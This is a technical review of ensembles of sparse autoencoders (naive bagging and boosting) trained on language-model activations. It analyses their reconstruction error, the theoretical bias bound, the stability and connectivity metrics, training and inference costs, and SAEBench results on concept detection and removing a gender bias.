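| Gemma 2-2B | 0.920 | 0.995 | 716.7 | 46.5 | 165.2 | 32% |

On all three models, boosting brings the error well below the lowest that averaging could reach with any number of seeds, so it reduces the error that the seeds share.

But each added SAE removes a much smaller share of its input than the base SAE does. The base SAEs capture around 90% of the variance, while the average later SAE removes between 16% and 41% of the error it receives. The error falls most slowly on GELU-1L, the only one of the three models whose SAEs use an L1 penalty. This fits the calculation above but isn't strong evidence for it, because the language model changes along with the SAE type.

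The Pythia-160M result is probably the least informative, though it looks the most impressive, because eight TopK SAEs together may use more active latents than the activation has dimensions. The error also varies a lot between runs, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 ± 0.5.

Gadgil and colleagues say that naive bagging has a higher total L0 than boosting, and they attribute the difference to redundant features. Since naive bagging has eight times the L0 of a base SAE, this implies that the later SAEs in a boosted ensemble activate fewer latents per token, on average, than the first. This would be expected if reconstructing most of the residual would reduce the error by less than it would add to the sparsity penalty.

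They also argue that the first SAE learns broad, high-level features and the last learns specific ones. This is plausible because an SAE with a limited number of latents gains most from features that occur often, and once it has coded those, the rarer ones make up more of what is left. Their evidence is one pair of automatically written descriptions for each of four language models. The pair that fits best is from Pythia-160M, where a latent in the first SAE responds to words associated with programming concepts and one in the last responds to technology text with terms such as "tokens", "syntax error" and "Java".

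The other pairs are less convincing. On GELU-1L, the first SAE's latent responds to the word "where", and the last SAE's responds to technical terms and symbols in equations and scientific discussions. If anything, the later concept is broader. On Pythia-70M, the first SAE's latent responds to "your" and related pronouns, and the last SAE's responds to statistical significance in research writing. Since "where" and "your" are common words, these pairs may still go from frequent to rare, but frequency is not the same as conceptual level. Gadgil and colleagues do not report the share of tokens on which each stage's latents fire, which would be easy to compute and would settle the question about frequency.

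### The bias bound

The theoretical case for boosting is Proposition A.8 of Gadgil and colleagues, which says that the bias stays below some constant $\varepsilon$ as the number of SAEs grows. Write $\bar g_J(a)$ for the average output of a boosted ensemble of $J$ SAEs over all random starts, with the training set fixed. The proposition rests on two assumptions. Assumption A.4 says that the bias on a new activation exceeds the average bias on the $N$ training activations by at most $\varepsilon_G$:

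$$\|a - \bar g_J(a)\|_2^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|a^{(n)} - \bar g_J(a^{(n)})\|_2^2 + \varepsilon_G.$$

Under Assumption A.6, the average on the right-hand side is at most $\varepsilon_I$ as $J$ goes to infinity. Substituting this bound gives a bias of at most $\varepsilon_I + \varepsilon_G$, which completes the proof.

The proof never uses the fact that each SAE trains on a residual. It also doesn't establish how small the constants are, so its conclusion does not separate boosting from averaging. The bias of naive bagging is $B$ for any number of SAEs, so it is also bounded by a constant. A reason to expect $\varepsilon_I$ to be much smaller than $B$ would favour boosting, but the proposition assumes $\varepsilon_I$ instead of deriving it.

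Gadgil and colleagues call the result unsurprising given the assumptions and say it is useful for showing where boosting may fail. Assumption A.4 can fail on text unlike the training data, and A.6 can fail if the SAEs are too constrained. The silent second SAE in the L1 calculation is an example of A.6 failing, because if every later SAE stays silent, $\varepsilon_I$ is no better than the error of the first. As evidence for A.6, they cite the training error, which fell with each of the eight stages. The case for boosting therefore rests on the experiments, which measure the reconstruction error directly.

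### What the residual contains

Whether a lower error means more of the language model's own features depends on what is in the residual. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this for public collections of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They model an SAE's error as the sum of three parts:

- features of the language model for which the SAE has no latent
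- a dense part of the activation that no small set of directions can represent
- errors that the SAE itself introduces when it codes the features it does have.

Boosting is meant to find features missing from the dictionary. To estimate how much of the error these features account for, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error vector from the activation $a$ with a linear map. They reasoned that if a direction $y$ is missing, it contributes roughly $(y \cdot a)\,y$ to the error, which is linear in $a$. The SAE's own coding errors depend on which latents fired, so they should mostly be nonlinear in $a$.

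The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the SAE. This share fell as SAEs got wider or less sparse. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the error that the map could not predict stayed about the same size as SAEs got wider at a fixed L0. This fits the idea that wider SAEs learn more of the missing features but keep making their own errors. The linearly predictable share is only an upper estimate for missing features, since some of the dense part is predictable too.

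Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations built from a real SAE's features, with known amounts of noise added. Their estimates of the dense part and the introduced errors had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the noise. The method did not work as expected when they used sums of random vectors instead.

They then trained new SAEs on the error of a first SAE, which had about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. This is close to boosting, but boosting would train on the whole error, whereas they trained one SAE on the predictable part and another on the unpredictable part, for about 100 million tokens. The two parts were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the predictable part left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the other left 59%. Automatically written explanations of 1,000 latents from each SAE scored about 5 percentage points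 higher for the SAE trained on the predictable part.

Both differences point in the expected direction, but they are small. The unpredictable part may be mostly the first SAE's own mistakes, yet an SAE trained on it captured 41% of its variance, with latents that were nearly as easy to explain. Perhaps the linear map misses some real features, or perhaps an SAE's mistakes follow recognisable patterns. Engels and colleagues found that large SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as small ones. A latent that fires wherever the first SAE reconstructs legal text badly could therefore easily get a sensible explanation about legal text, even though it reflects the first SAE's mistakes and not a feature of the language model.

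At every stage after the first, a boosted ensemble may learn features that only correct an earlier SAE's mistakes, because each new SAE adds its own coding errors to the next residual. One could test for this by looking for the ensemble's late features in much larger SAEs trained directly on the activations. The larger SAEs should contain features that the first SAE had no room for, but not corrections to one particular SAE's mistakes.

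### One dictionary, many residuals

Matching-pursuit SAEs also work on successive residuals, but within a single SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) adapted them from an older signal-processing algorithm. They have no separate encoder. At each step, they pick the feature $f_i$ with the largest projection $f_i \cdot r$ on the current residual $r$, subtract that projection, and repeat with what remains. Each new residual is at right angles to the feature just used, and each step reduces the squared error by $(f_i \cdot r)^2$.

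Gadgil and colleagues argue that matching pursuit, unlike their boosting method, is not an ensemble because every step draws on the same features. Each boosting stage has a new dictionary and uses many latents at once, while matching pursuit uses one latent per step from a shared dictionary. Matching pursuit trains that dictionary on the error left after the final step, so the features adapt to the whole sequence, whereas the first SAE in boosting trains as if no others would follow.

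Matching pursuit chooses greedily, so it can miss the best code. Suppose a dictionary contains east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and slanted (0.8, 0.6). Two steps could code the point (2, 1) exactly, as 2 × east + 1 × north. But the point's projections are 2 on east, 1 on north and 2.2 on slanted, so matching pursuit starts with slanted, leaving a residual of (0.24, −0.32). The largest projection is now 0.24 on east, and after that step the residual is (0, −0.32), with a squared error of about 0.10. Costa and colleagues list this lack of global optimality among the method's limits.

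Extra matching pursuit steps never raise the error, whereas changing $k$ after training can make a TopK SAE worse. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) traces this property and a convergence proof to Mallat and Zhang's original 1993 algorithm. On four vision models, Costa and colleagues found that matching pursuit explained more variance than the other SAE types at similar sparsity. It also did best on a small synthetic problem with 20 concepts arranged in a two-level tree. There it recovered both the split between levels and the similarity within them, except when similar concepts overlapped heavily.

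Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) got less encouraging results from a larger synthetic test, *SynthSAEBench*. They generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and trained several types of SAE with 4,096 latents each. Matching pursuit improved reconstruction but did not learn the true features. With so many features in so few dimensions, each one overlaps slightly with many others, so a sum of a few dozen active features also projects slightly onto directions that belong to none of them. The greedy steps can use those chance overlaps to reduce the error. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activation from the first part of their dictionary alone, recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction.

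Ordinary SAEs can also reconstruct activations well while learning poor features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four SAE types explained 67% to 73% of the variance in synthetic activations but recovered almost none of the 3,200 true features. TopK was the exception, but only in one of two settings. In the other, all four types found only the most frequent features.

Boosting ought to fix that failure, because a second SAE could learn the next most frequent group from the residual. But it could equally reduce the error through chance overlaps, as matching pursuit did. Each boosted stage chooses its latents in a single pass with an ordinary encoder, which leaves less room for fitting chance overlaps than dozens of greedy steps do, but eight stages in a row leave more room than one. Nobody seems to have run a boosted ensemble on synthetic data with known features.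 Until someone does, we can't tell from the drop in error whether the later stages are learning new groups or fitting overlaps.

### Putting dead latents to work on the residual

Many SAEs already fit the residual during ordinary training. Some latents stop firing early on and then get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so they stay dead. An auxiliary loss revives them by training the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. If $e = a - \hat a$ is the SAE's error on an activation and $\hat e$ is a reconstruction of $e$ from dead latents only, the training loss gains a term

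$$\alpha\,\|e - \hat e\|_2^2,$$

where $\alpha$ is a small weight. The experiments in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) use a loss of this kind for both matching-pursuit SAEs and TopK SAEs that refine their coefficients over several steps.

The term resembles a boosting stage inside a single training run, except that the live latents keep changing while the dead ones learn. In a TopK SAE, a revived latent competes with the others for the same $k$ places. The number of latents and the L0 therefore don't change, so the method can only recover wasted capacity. A boosted stage, by contrast, adds 16,000 new latents and allows more latents to be active at once. SAE Boost, a related method for adapting an SAE to a particular subject domain, uses only one such stage.

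## Eight small SAEs compared with one large SAE: stability, diversity and cost

An ensemble of eight SAEs has eight times as many latents as the base SAE, however one combines the outputs. Some of its advantage could come from the extra latents, and the compute used to train eight SAEs could instead train one large SAE. In their 2025 preprint, Gadgil and colleagues compared their ensembles only with a single SAE of ordinary size. The 2026 version adds a comparison with an expanded SAE that has as many latents as the whole ensemble.

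### The expanded SAE

The expanded SAE has 131,072 latents on GELU-1L and 129,024 on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2-2B. Gadgil and colleagues matched its L0 to that of the boosted ensemble, which is roughly 800 on GELU-1L, 1,000 on Pythia-160M and 2,700 on Gemma. Naive bagging has the same L0 as boosting on Pythia-160M. On the other two models its L0 is much higher, and they found it impractical to match even with a very small sparsity coefficient.

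With ideal training, a large SAE would do at least as well as an averaged ensemble of ReLU SAEs with the same L0, but actual training fell short of this. Gadgil and colleagues put the reconstruction back into the language model and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text survived, with 1 meaning all of it. The expanded SAE scored 0.978 on both Pythia-160M and Gemma, compared with 0.977 and 0.978 for the base SAE and 1.000 on both for boosting. On Gemma, the expanded SAE had eight times as many latents as the base SAE and nearly three times the L0, but did no better on this test. That suggests the training didn't put the extra latents to good use.

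The amount of training data may be part of the reason. Gadgil and colleagues give no separate token count for the expanded SAE, but the training times they report are consistent with a single pass over the 800 million tokens used to train each of the other SAEs. The expanded SAE took 5.2 to 6.3 times as long to train as the base SAE, and eight passes would have taken at least eight times as long, even if the larger SAE were no slower per token. The eight members of an ensemble processed 6.4 billion tokens in total, because each trained on the same 800 million.

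This is less unfair than it sounds, because a larger SAE needs more compute to process each token. The expanded SAE could have trained on 1.0 to 1.2 billion tokens with the compute that naive bagging used, or on 1.3 to 1.7 billion with the compute that boosting used. Training it on 6.4 billion would have taken 41 to 50 times as much compute as training the base SAE. At equal compute, the expanded SAE would therefore get somewhat more data, but far less than eight times as much.

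### How the stability score depends on the number of runs

For every feature in one of a method's five runs, Gadgil and colleagues looked for the most similar feature in any of the other four. The stability score of run $s$ is the average of these best matches:

$$\text{Stability}_s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{s' \neq s,\; j}\; f_i^{(s)} \cdot f_j^{(s')}$$

Features have length 1, so the product is a cosine similarity. The table gives averages over the five runs, with an uncertainty of at most 0.003 for the base SAE and the two ensembles.

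| Language model | Base SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting | Expanded SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.372 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.677 | 0.731 | 0.680 | 0.204 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.581 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 0.268 |

Naive bagging scores higher on stability than the base SAE on all three models, even though its features are unchanged base SAE features. The score is higher because each feature has more candidates for its best match, and adding candidates can raise the maximum similarity but not lower it. On GELU-1L, a base SAE feature has 65,536 candidates from four other dictionaries. With naive bagging, each of the other four runs is an ensemble of eight SAEs, so a feature has 524,288 candidates from 32 dictionaries.

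The pool of dictionaries available for matching accounts for the whole gain. Training 33 base SAEs from different seeds and applying the same formula would give the same expected score of 0.745 without any ensemble, because each feature would have 32 other dictionaries to match, as in naive bagging, and all of them would come from the same training procedure.

A single rare feature shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one run in ten learns the feature, and its best match has a cosine of 0.9 if another run has learned it too and 0.3 otherwise. With four other dictionaries, the chance of at least one match is $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%, and the expected score is 0.51. With 32 other dictionaries, the chance rises to 97% and the expected score to 0.88, even though nine runs in ten still miss the feature.

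The measured gains, between 0.04 and 0.05, are much smaller than this, probably because few features recur at intermediate rates. In Gerasimov and colleagues' seed study of 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2, many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. Extra dictionaries do little for a feature that already has a match or will never get one. The effect is larger under Paulo and Belrose's stricter matching, where 42% of features are shared with one other run and about 65% with at least one of eight.

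A second ensemble, trained by repeating the whole procedure, will contain counterparts for more of the first ensemble's features than a second base SAE will. The ensemble's catalogue of features is therefore more reproducible as a whole, but a user who picks one feature from it has no more reason to trust that feature than if it had come from a single SAE.

Boosting scores only 0.002 or 0.003 above the base SAE, about the size of the uncertainty. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that boosting could learn more specific features, which would hurt its stability. It is still a little surprising that the two scores are so close. The second SAEs in two boosting runs train on different residuals, because the first SAEs differ, so one would expect them to agree less than two base SAEs do. Boosted features can also be matched against 32 dictionaries, although only four come from the same stage, and this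 larger pool may make up for the lower agreement. Separate scores for each stage would show whether it does.

### Why the expanded SAE scores so low

The size of the candidate pool can't explain the expanded SAE's low scores. On GELU-1L, each of its features has 4 × 131,072 candidates, as many as for an ensemble and eight times as many as for a base SAE, yet its score is about half the base SAE's.

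A dictionary of random directions gives a baseline for these scores. The best match to a given vector among 524,288 random directions in 512 dimensions has an expected cosine of about 0.21. The corresponding baselines for the dimensions of Pythia-160M and Gemma are about 0.17 and 0.10. The expanded SAE on Pythia-160M scores 0.204, barely above the baseline for an untrained dictionary. Base SAEs have slightly lower baselines because their pools are smaller, and they score far above them on all three models.

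One possible reason is that most latents of the expanded SAE died early in training, which would leave their directions close to their random starting points. If the dead latents scored 0.17 on Pythia-160M and the live ones matched as well as those of a base SAE, only about 6% of the latents would be alive. The same calculation gives about a third alive on GELU-1L and Gemma. These are rough illustrations, since the live latents of a large SAE probably match less well than those of a base SAE.

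Another possibility is that the latents are alive but training did little to fix their directions. The expanded SAE on Pythia-160M may use about 1,000 latents to reconstruct a vector with 768 coordinates, and almost any large set of directions can do that. Both problems appeared in the densest SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained.

A shortage of data is a weaker explanation for this model, because L0 and dictionary size are both eight times larger in the expanded SAE, so its average latent fires as often as the base SAE's. On GELU-1L, the expanded SAE's average latent fires about a quarter as often as the base SAE's, so a shortage of data may matter more there.

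Dictionary size also matters, apart from L0. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes an extreme case, an SAE with only 15 latents, trained on whole sentences with five different seeds. On average, 93.3% of the features had a one-to-one match in another run with a cosine above 0.7. The expanded SAE has both more latents and a higher L0 than the base SAE, so we can't tell which one caused its low score. An expanded SAE with the L0 of the base SAE would separate the two effects, and it would also be sparser and probably more useful.

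The ensembles are far more stable than the expanded SAE, but so is a single base SAE. This stability comes from keeping each SAE small and fairly sparse, and combining eight of them adds only a larger pool of features.

### Separating stability from pool size

A fair stability score must not depend on the size of the pool. The reappearance probability of Gerasimov and colleagues meets this requirement because it counts matches separately for each run. For the rare feature above, adding runs makes the estimate more precise but leaves it near 0.1. Naive bagging takes its features from base SAEs, so we know without testing that their average reappearance probability equals that of a base SAE.

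One-to-one matching, which Song and colleagues use in their consistency measure, is a weaker remedy. It prevents two copies of a feature in one ensemble from both matching the same copy in the other. In the earlier example of a feature that one run in ten learns, a copy in one base SAE has a match in another 10% of the time. Between two ensembles of eight, a copy has a match 57% of the time if matches can be reused and about 45% of the time under one-to-one matching, so most of the inflation remains.

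The simplest fix for the published score would be to give every method the same number of independently trained dictionaries to match. For boosting, this means comparing the third SAE of one run with the third SAEs of the other four runs, and likewise for each stage. Removing candidates cannot raise a best match, so boosting would score at most 0.707, 0.680 and 0.583 on the three models. It would therefore beat the base SAE by at most 0.003, and may well do worse.

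Scoring untrained dictionaries of each size, to replace the calculated random level with a measured one, and leaving out latents that never fire would be useful further controls for the expanded SAE. A dispute over another method shows why such controls matter. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that TopK SAEs trained on a vision model had a stability of only about 0.5 across four seeds, and proposed a constrained SAE, which ties its features to the data, as a more stable alternative. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the reported gain to the experimental design. The runs shared an initial decoder, so they could end up with similar features without having converged on them. The stability measure also did not subtract the data's mean, and features that stay near that mean have high cosine similarity to each other.

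The SAEs in naive bagging start from different weights, so the first objection doesn't apply to them. The second might, because the stability formula uses raw features without subtracting any mean. Nobody seems to have checked whether this matters for ensembles.

### Connectivity and the number of distinct features

Gadgil and colleagues also claim that ensembles have more diverse features. One of their measures is connectivity, which they take from *Archetypal SAE*. Let $C$ be the matrix of coefficients on the test data, with one row per token and one column per latent. Then

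$$\text{Connectivity} = 1 - \frac{1}{m^2}\,\|C^\top C\|_0,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. Entry $(i, j)$ of $C^\top C$ is above zero when latents $i$ and $j$ fire together on at least one token. Connectivity is therefore one minus the share of latent pairs that are ever active together. Gadgil and colleagues describe a high score as a sign that many different activations can be combined, but the formula gives the opposite. A score near 1 means that almost no pair of latents ever fires together.

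High connectivity could still be a good sign, for example if the latents respond to specific things that rarely occur together, but it could also mean that many latents hardly fire. Three latents that fire together on a token have a connectivity of 0. Adding three silent latents raises it to 0.75, because only 9 of the 36 entries are then above zero.

The last column of this table gives the connectivity of an ensemble of one base SAE and seven SAEs whose latents never fire, calculated from the published scores by the same reasoning.

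| Language model | Base SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting | Base SAE plus seven silent SAEs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.945 | 0.989 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.768 | 0.769 | 0.989 | 0.996 |

The useless ensemble would score higher than boosting on every model. Some latents in a boosted ensemble's later SAEs must fire, since those SAEs remove much of the remaining error, but the score doesn't measure how many. Boosting could reach its connectivity on GELU-1L with as few as 23% of its latents ever firing on the test data, and on Gemma with as few as 10%. Part of the rise on these two models is probably because the later SAEs activate far fewer latents per token than the first, on average about 60 against 380 on GELU-1L, so fewer pairs can fire together. That doesn't explain the rise on Pythia-160M, where every SAE activates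 128 latents per token.

Connectivity cannot distinguish an ensemble full of duplicate features from one full of new features, so naive bagging's unchanged score is expected in either case. Eight identical copies of an SAE would repeat the same pattern of feature pairs 64 times, leaving the share of pairs that fire together unchanged. Eight SAEs with different features but similar firing statistics would give about the same share.

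The 2025 preprint uses a more direct measure, counting the features whose absolute cosine with every other feature in the same dictionary is at most 0.7. On GELU-1L, 16,277 of the base SAE's 16,384 features meet this threshold. Of the 131,072 features in each ensemble, 53,087 meet it for naive bagging and 130,913 for boosting. The shares on the other two models are similar, at 39% and 46% for naive bagging and 91% and over 99% for boosting.

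This count also includes silent latents, because their random directions are far from everything else. One base SAE and seven silent ones would score about 130,965 on GELU-1L, slightly more than boosting. The count is still informative about naive bagging, whose members all train in the ordinary way, but it understates the number of distinct features. A feature that all eight runs found counts as zero instead of one, because each copy has seven near neighbours. If the 77,985 features that failed the test came in groups of eight, they would add about 9,700 distinct features, and if they came in pairs, about 39,000. The ensemble would then have somewhere between 63,000 and 92,000 distinct directions, four to six times as many as the base SAE. That is a substantial gain for eight times the training, provided that the unmatched directions represent different concepts rather than different ways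 of describing the same region.

### Training time, inference time and storage

Gadgil and colleagues timed all the methods on one H100 GPU. The training times in the table are multiples of a base SAE's training time, which was about 3 hours on GELU-1L, 6 on Pythia-160M and 11 on Gemma. The L0 values are rounded, and those for the expanded SAE are based on the assumption that its L0 exactly matches that of boosting.

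| Method | Time, GELU-1L | Time, Pythia-160M | Time, Gemma 2-2B | L0, GELU-1L | L0, Pythia-160M | L0, Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base SAE | 1 | 1 | 1 | 380 | 128 | 950 |
| Expanded SAE | 6.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Naive bagging | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3,000 | 1,024 | 7,600 |
| Boosting | 10.7 | 8.4 | 11.3 | 800 | 1,000 | 2,700 |

The expanded SAE takes less compute to train than naive bagging, even though both have the same number of weights. This is probably because some of the work, such as running the language model to produce activations, doesn't grow with the size of the SAE, and eight separate runs do it eight times instead of once. If so, training all the members of a naive-bagging ensemble side by side on one stream of activations would take roughly as much compute as training the expanded SAE.

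Naive bagging also parallelises easily. With eight GPUs, the ensemble on Gemma takes about 11 hours to train, the same as one base SAE, although parallelising doesn't reduce the total compute. Boosting can't be parallelised this way because each SAE can only be trained after the previous ones are finished. On the same model, it took more than five days.

Boosting takes longer even on a single GPU because every stage reruns all the earlier SAEs to recompute the residual. Over eight stages this adds 0 + 1 + … + 7 = 28 forward passes over the training data. Dividing the extra time by 28 gives the time for one pass, which is about 10% of a base SAE's training time on GELU-1L, 12% on Gemma and under 2% on Pythia-160M. It is unclear why this share is so much lower on Pythia-160M.

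The number of extra passes grows with the square of the ensemble's size. Sixteen SAEs would need 120, and the total compute on Gemma would be about 30 times that of a base SAE, compared with 16 times for naive bagging. Saving the residuals to disk after each stage would cut the passes for eight SAEs from 28 to seven, but it requires terabytes of storage for a model of Gemma's size.

These ratios vary between experiments. In the smaller experiments on Pythia-70M, a base SAE took 21 minutes, the expanded SAE and naive bagging each took 11 times as long, and boosting took 16 times as long. Eight separate runs should take 8 times as long as one, so the measured times must include some overhead.

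At inference, a base SAE took 0.30 seconds per batch on Gemma, the expanded SAE 0.34, naive bagging 1.40 and boosting 1.63. Gadgil and colleagues consider the differences negligible in practice. That is reasonable for examining a few texts, but the ensembles take about five times as long as the base SAE, which matters when searching a billion tokens for a concept. The timings are also noisy. The base SAE's 95% interval on Gemma is ±0.50 seconds around a mean of 0.30, which suggests that a few slow batches, perhaps at start-up, dominate the average.

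Much of naive bagging's extra inference time may be avoidable, because a bagged ensemble of ReLU or JumpReLU SAEs is equivalent to a single large SAE, which should run about as fast as the expanded SAE. But a boosted ensemble has to run its stages in order on any hardware.

The ensemble and the expanded SAE each need eight times the storage of a base SAE. For Gemma, that is about 595 million weights, or 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each, more than a quarter of the size of the language model. For the tiny GELU-1L, the ensemble has more than 40 times as many weights as the model.

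Saving the coefficients for later analysis is even more demanding, because a sparse code must include the index of each latent that fired as well as its coefficient. At four bytes per index and two per coefficient, naive bagging on Gemma takes about ten times as much space per token as the original activation, which is 2,304 two-byte numbers. Boosting and the expanded SAE take about three and a half times as much.

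People or language models also need more time to explain the features. An ensemble on Gemma has 129,024 features to explain instead of 16,128. Song and colleagues point out that researchers can reuse the explanations of features that recur between runs, but have to repeat the work for each new SAE when the features differ. In naive bagging, more than half of the ensemble's features have a near-duplicate elsewhere in the ensemble that could share the same explanation, but someone has to find the duplicates first.

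## Concept detection, bias removal and other practical tests

Training eight SAEs is worth the extra compute only if their latents are more useful than those of a single SAE. Gadgil and colleagues tested their ensembles mainly on detecting concepts in text and removing a gender bias from a classifier, and also on several smaller tasks. The tests come from *SAEBench*, a suite that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) built to compare SAEs on more than sparsity and reconstruction.

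The main results are for Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. Its base SAEs use ReLU and were trained on 100 million tokens. Each has 32,768 latents, so an ensemble of eight has 262,144. Gadgil and colleagues repeated the tasks with the Pythia-160M and Gemma 2-2B SAEs from their reconstruction experiments. Each score below is a mean over five runs, and the number after ± is the half-width of its 95% confidence interval.

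### Detecting a concept with one latent

This test measures how well a single latent can stand in for a concept, such as a text being in French. It has three steps:

1. Run the SAE on every token of each text and average each latent's coefficients over the text.
2. For each latent, subtract its average on training texts without the concept from its average on training texts with it. Keep the latent with the largest difference.
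3. Train a logistic regression classifier on that latent alone and measure its accuracy on new texts.

The four datasets cover the sentiment of Amazon reviews (one star or five), the programming language of GitHub code, the topic of news articles, and the language of European Parliament documents.

| Model and dataset | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, reviews | 0.618 ± 0.030 | 0.600 ± 0.032 | 0.631 ± 0.036 | 0.624 ± 0.037 |
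| Pythia-70M, code | 0.711 ± 0.020 | 0.682 ± 0.025 | 0.715 ± 0.012 | 0.682 ± 0.021 |
| Pythia-70M, news | 0.733 ± 0.021 | 0.746 ± 0.021 | 0.742 ± 0.037 | 0.759 ± 0.021 |
| Pythia-70M, parliament | 0.938 ± 0.016 | 0.942 ± 0.009 | 0.943 ± 0.016 | 0.920 ± 0.015 |
| Pythia-160M, reviews | 0.663 ± 0.009 | 0.636 ± 0.007 | 0.702 ± 0.027 | 0.663 ± 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, code | 0.777 ± 0.032 | 0.740 ± 0.059 | 0.813 ± 0.002 | 0.762 ± 0.029 |
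| Pythia-160M, news | 0.810 ± 0.009 | 0.826 ± 0.003 | 0.819 ± 0.012 | 0.798 ± 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M, parliament | 0.938 ± 0.012 | 0.942 ± 0.005 | 0.945 ± 0.002 | 0.939 ± 0.008 |
| Gemma 2-2B, reviews | 0.797 ± 0.058 | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.883 ± 0.029 | 0.816 ± 0.053 |
| Gemma 2-2B, code | 0.666 ± 0.023 | 0.676 ± 0.011 | 0.691 ± 0.005 | 0.692 ± 0.004 |
| Gemma 2-2B, news | 0.828 ± 0.027 | 0.811 ± 0.026 | 0.863 ± 0.009 | 0.828 ± 0.039 |
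| Gemma 2-2B, parliament | 0.835 ± 0.047 | 0.738 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.008 | 0.867 ± 0.003 |

Naive bagging has a higher mean than the base SAE in all twelve rows and than the expanded SAE in ten. Its interval is separate from the base SAE's in only two rows, reviews and code on Pythia-160M. On Pythia-70M the gains are 0.013 or less and all the intervals overlap. On Gemma the gains are larger, up to 0.086, and the intervals overlap only at their edges. The twelve rows are not independent, because the four datasets for each model share the same SAEs.

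The gain probably comes from having eight SAEs to choose from. Naive bagging leaves every latent unchanged and divides every coefficient by eight, which changes neither the ranking in step 2 nor the accuracy in step 3. It therefore selects the strongest of the eight latents that the members would have selected separately. Training eight SAEs and picking the best one for each concept would give the same result without an ensemble. Picking from eight also makes the result depend less on one seed, which fits the narrower intervals on Gemma.

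Boosting beats the base SAE in only six rows and ties in two. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that boosting's latents, being specific, may separate the training texts without generalizing to new ones. Another possible reason is that step 2 usually selects a latent from the first SAE, which is an ordinary base SAE, because that step favours latents with large coefficients and the later SAEs code a small residual.

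### With five latents, the order reverses

Many concepts are spread over several latents, so the suite also trains the classifier on the few latents with the largest differences. These are the Pythia-70M scores for five latents:

| Dataset | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.702 ± 0.015 | 0.703 ± 0.005 | 0.689 ± 0.015 | 0.708 ± 0.016 |
| Code | 0.805 ± 0.004 | 0.786 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.005 | 0.795 ± 0.016 |
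| News | 0.851 ± 0.005 | 0.862 ± 0.011 | 0.783 ± 0.023 | 0.863 ± 0.008 |
| Parliament | 0.981 ± 0.003 | 0.986 ± 0.001 | 0.952 ± 0.004 | 0.988 ± 0.000 |

With five latents, naive bagging is worst on all four datasets, and on three of them its interval lies well below the base SAE's. Going from one latent to five raises accuracy on code by 0.094 for the base SAE but by only 0.013 for naive bagging. This would be expected if the five selected latents are near-copies of one feature from different members, since the extra copies would give the classifier almost no new information. With two latents, boosting is already ahead of naive bagging on all four datasets, though the intervals overlap.

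The ensemble's dictionary contains every member's own top five latents, so some choice of five must do at least as well as a single member. The selection rule doesn't find that choice because it ranks each latent separately and ignores redundancy. A rule that skipped latents similar to those already chosen would probably recover most of the lost performance.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the suite five times on one unchanged SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2-2B, and calculated how far apart two SAEs' single-run scores must be for the difference to exceed the variation between runs. For scores averaged over all datasets, the threshold is 0.035 with one latent and 0.012 with five. On Pythia-70M, naive bagging's average gain of 0.008 with one latent is below the threshold, while its average loss of 0.047 with five is above it. The thresholds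 would be smaller for means of five runs, but the loss is clearly a more trustworthy result than the gain.

None of the comparisons includes a classifier trained directly on the activations. Chanin cites earlier work in which logistic regression on the activations beat classifiers built on SAE latents. An ensemble that beats a base SAE by a few points may therefore still do worse than logistic regression, at least for concepts with labelled examples.

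### Removing a gender bias

Spurious correlation removal tests whether deleting a few latents can stop a classifier from relying on the wrong cue. The data are short professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. A linear classifier learns to tell, for example, professors from nurses, but its training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so it can do well by detecting gender. The suite then ranks the SAE's latents by how much they contribute to a separate probe, a linear classifier that predicts gender from the activations. It deletes the top 20 and tests the biased classifier on biographies balanced by gender and profession.

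The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

$A_{\text{biased}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{after}}$ is its accuracy after the deletion, and $A_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If these are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90, the score is 0.4. If the deletion lowers the accuracy to 0.55, the score is −0.4.

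| Model and pair | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | 0.039 ± 0.008 | 0.047 ± 0.014 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | 0.004 ± 0.006 | 0.006 ± 0.005 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.013 ± 0.011 |
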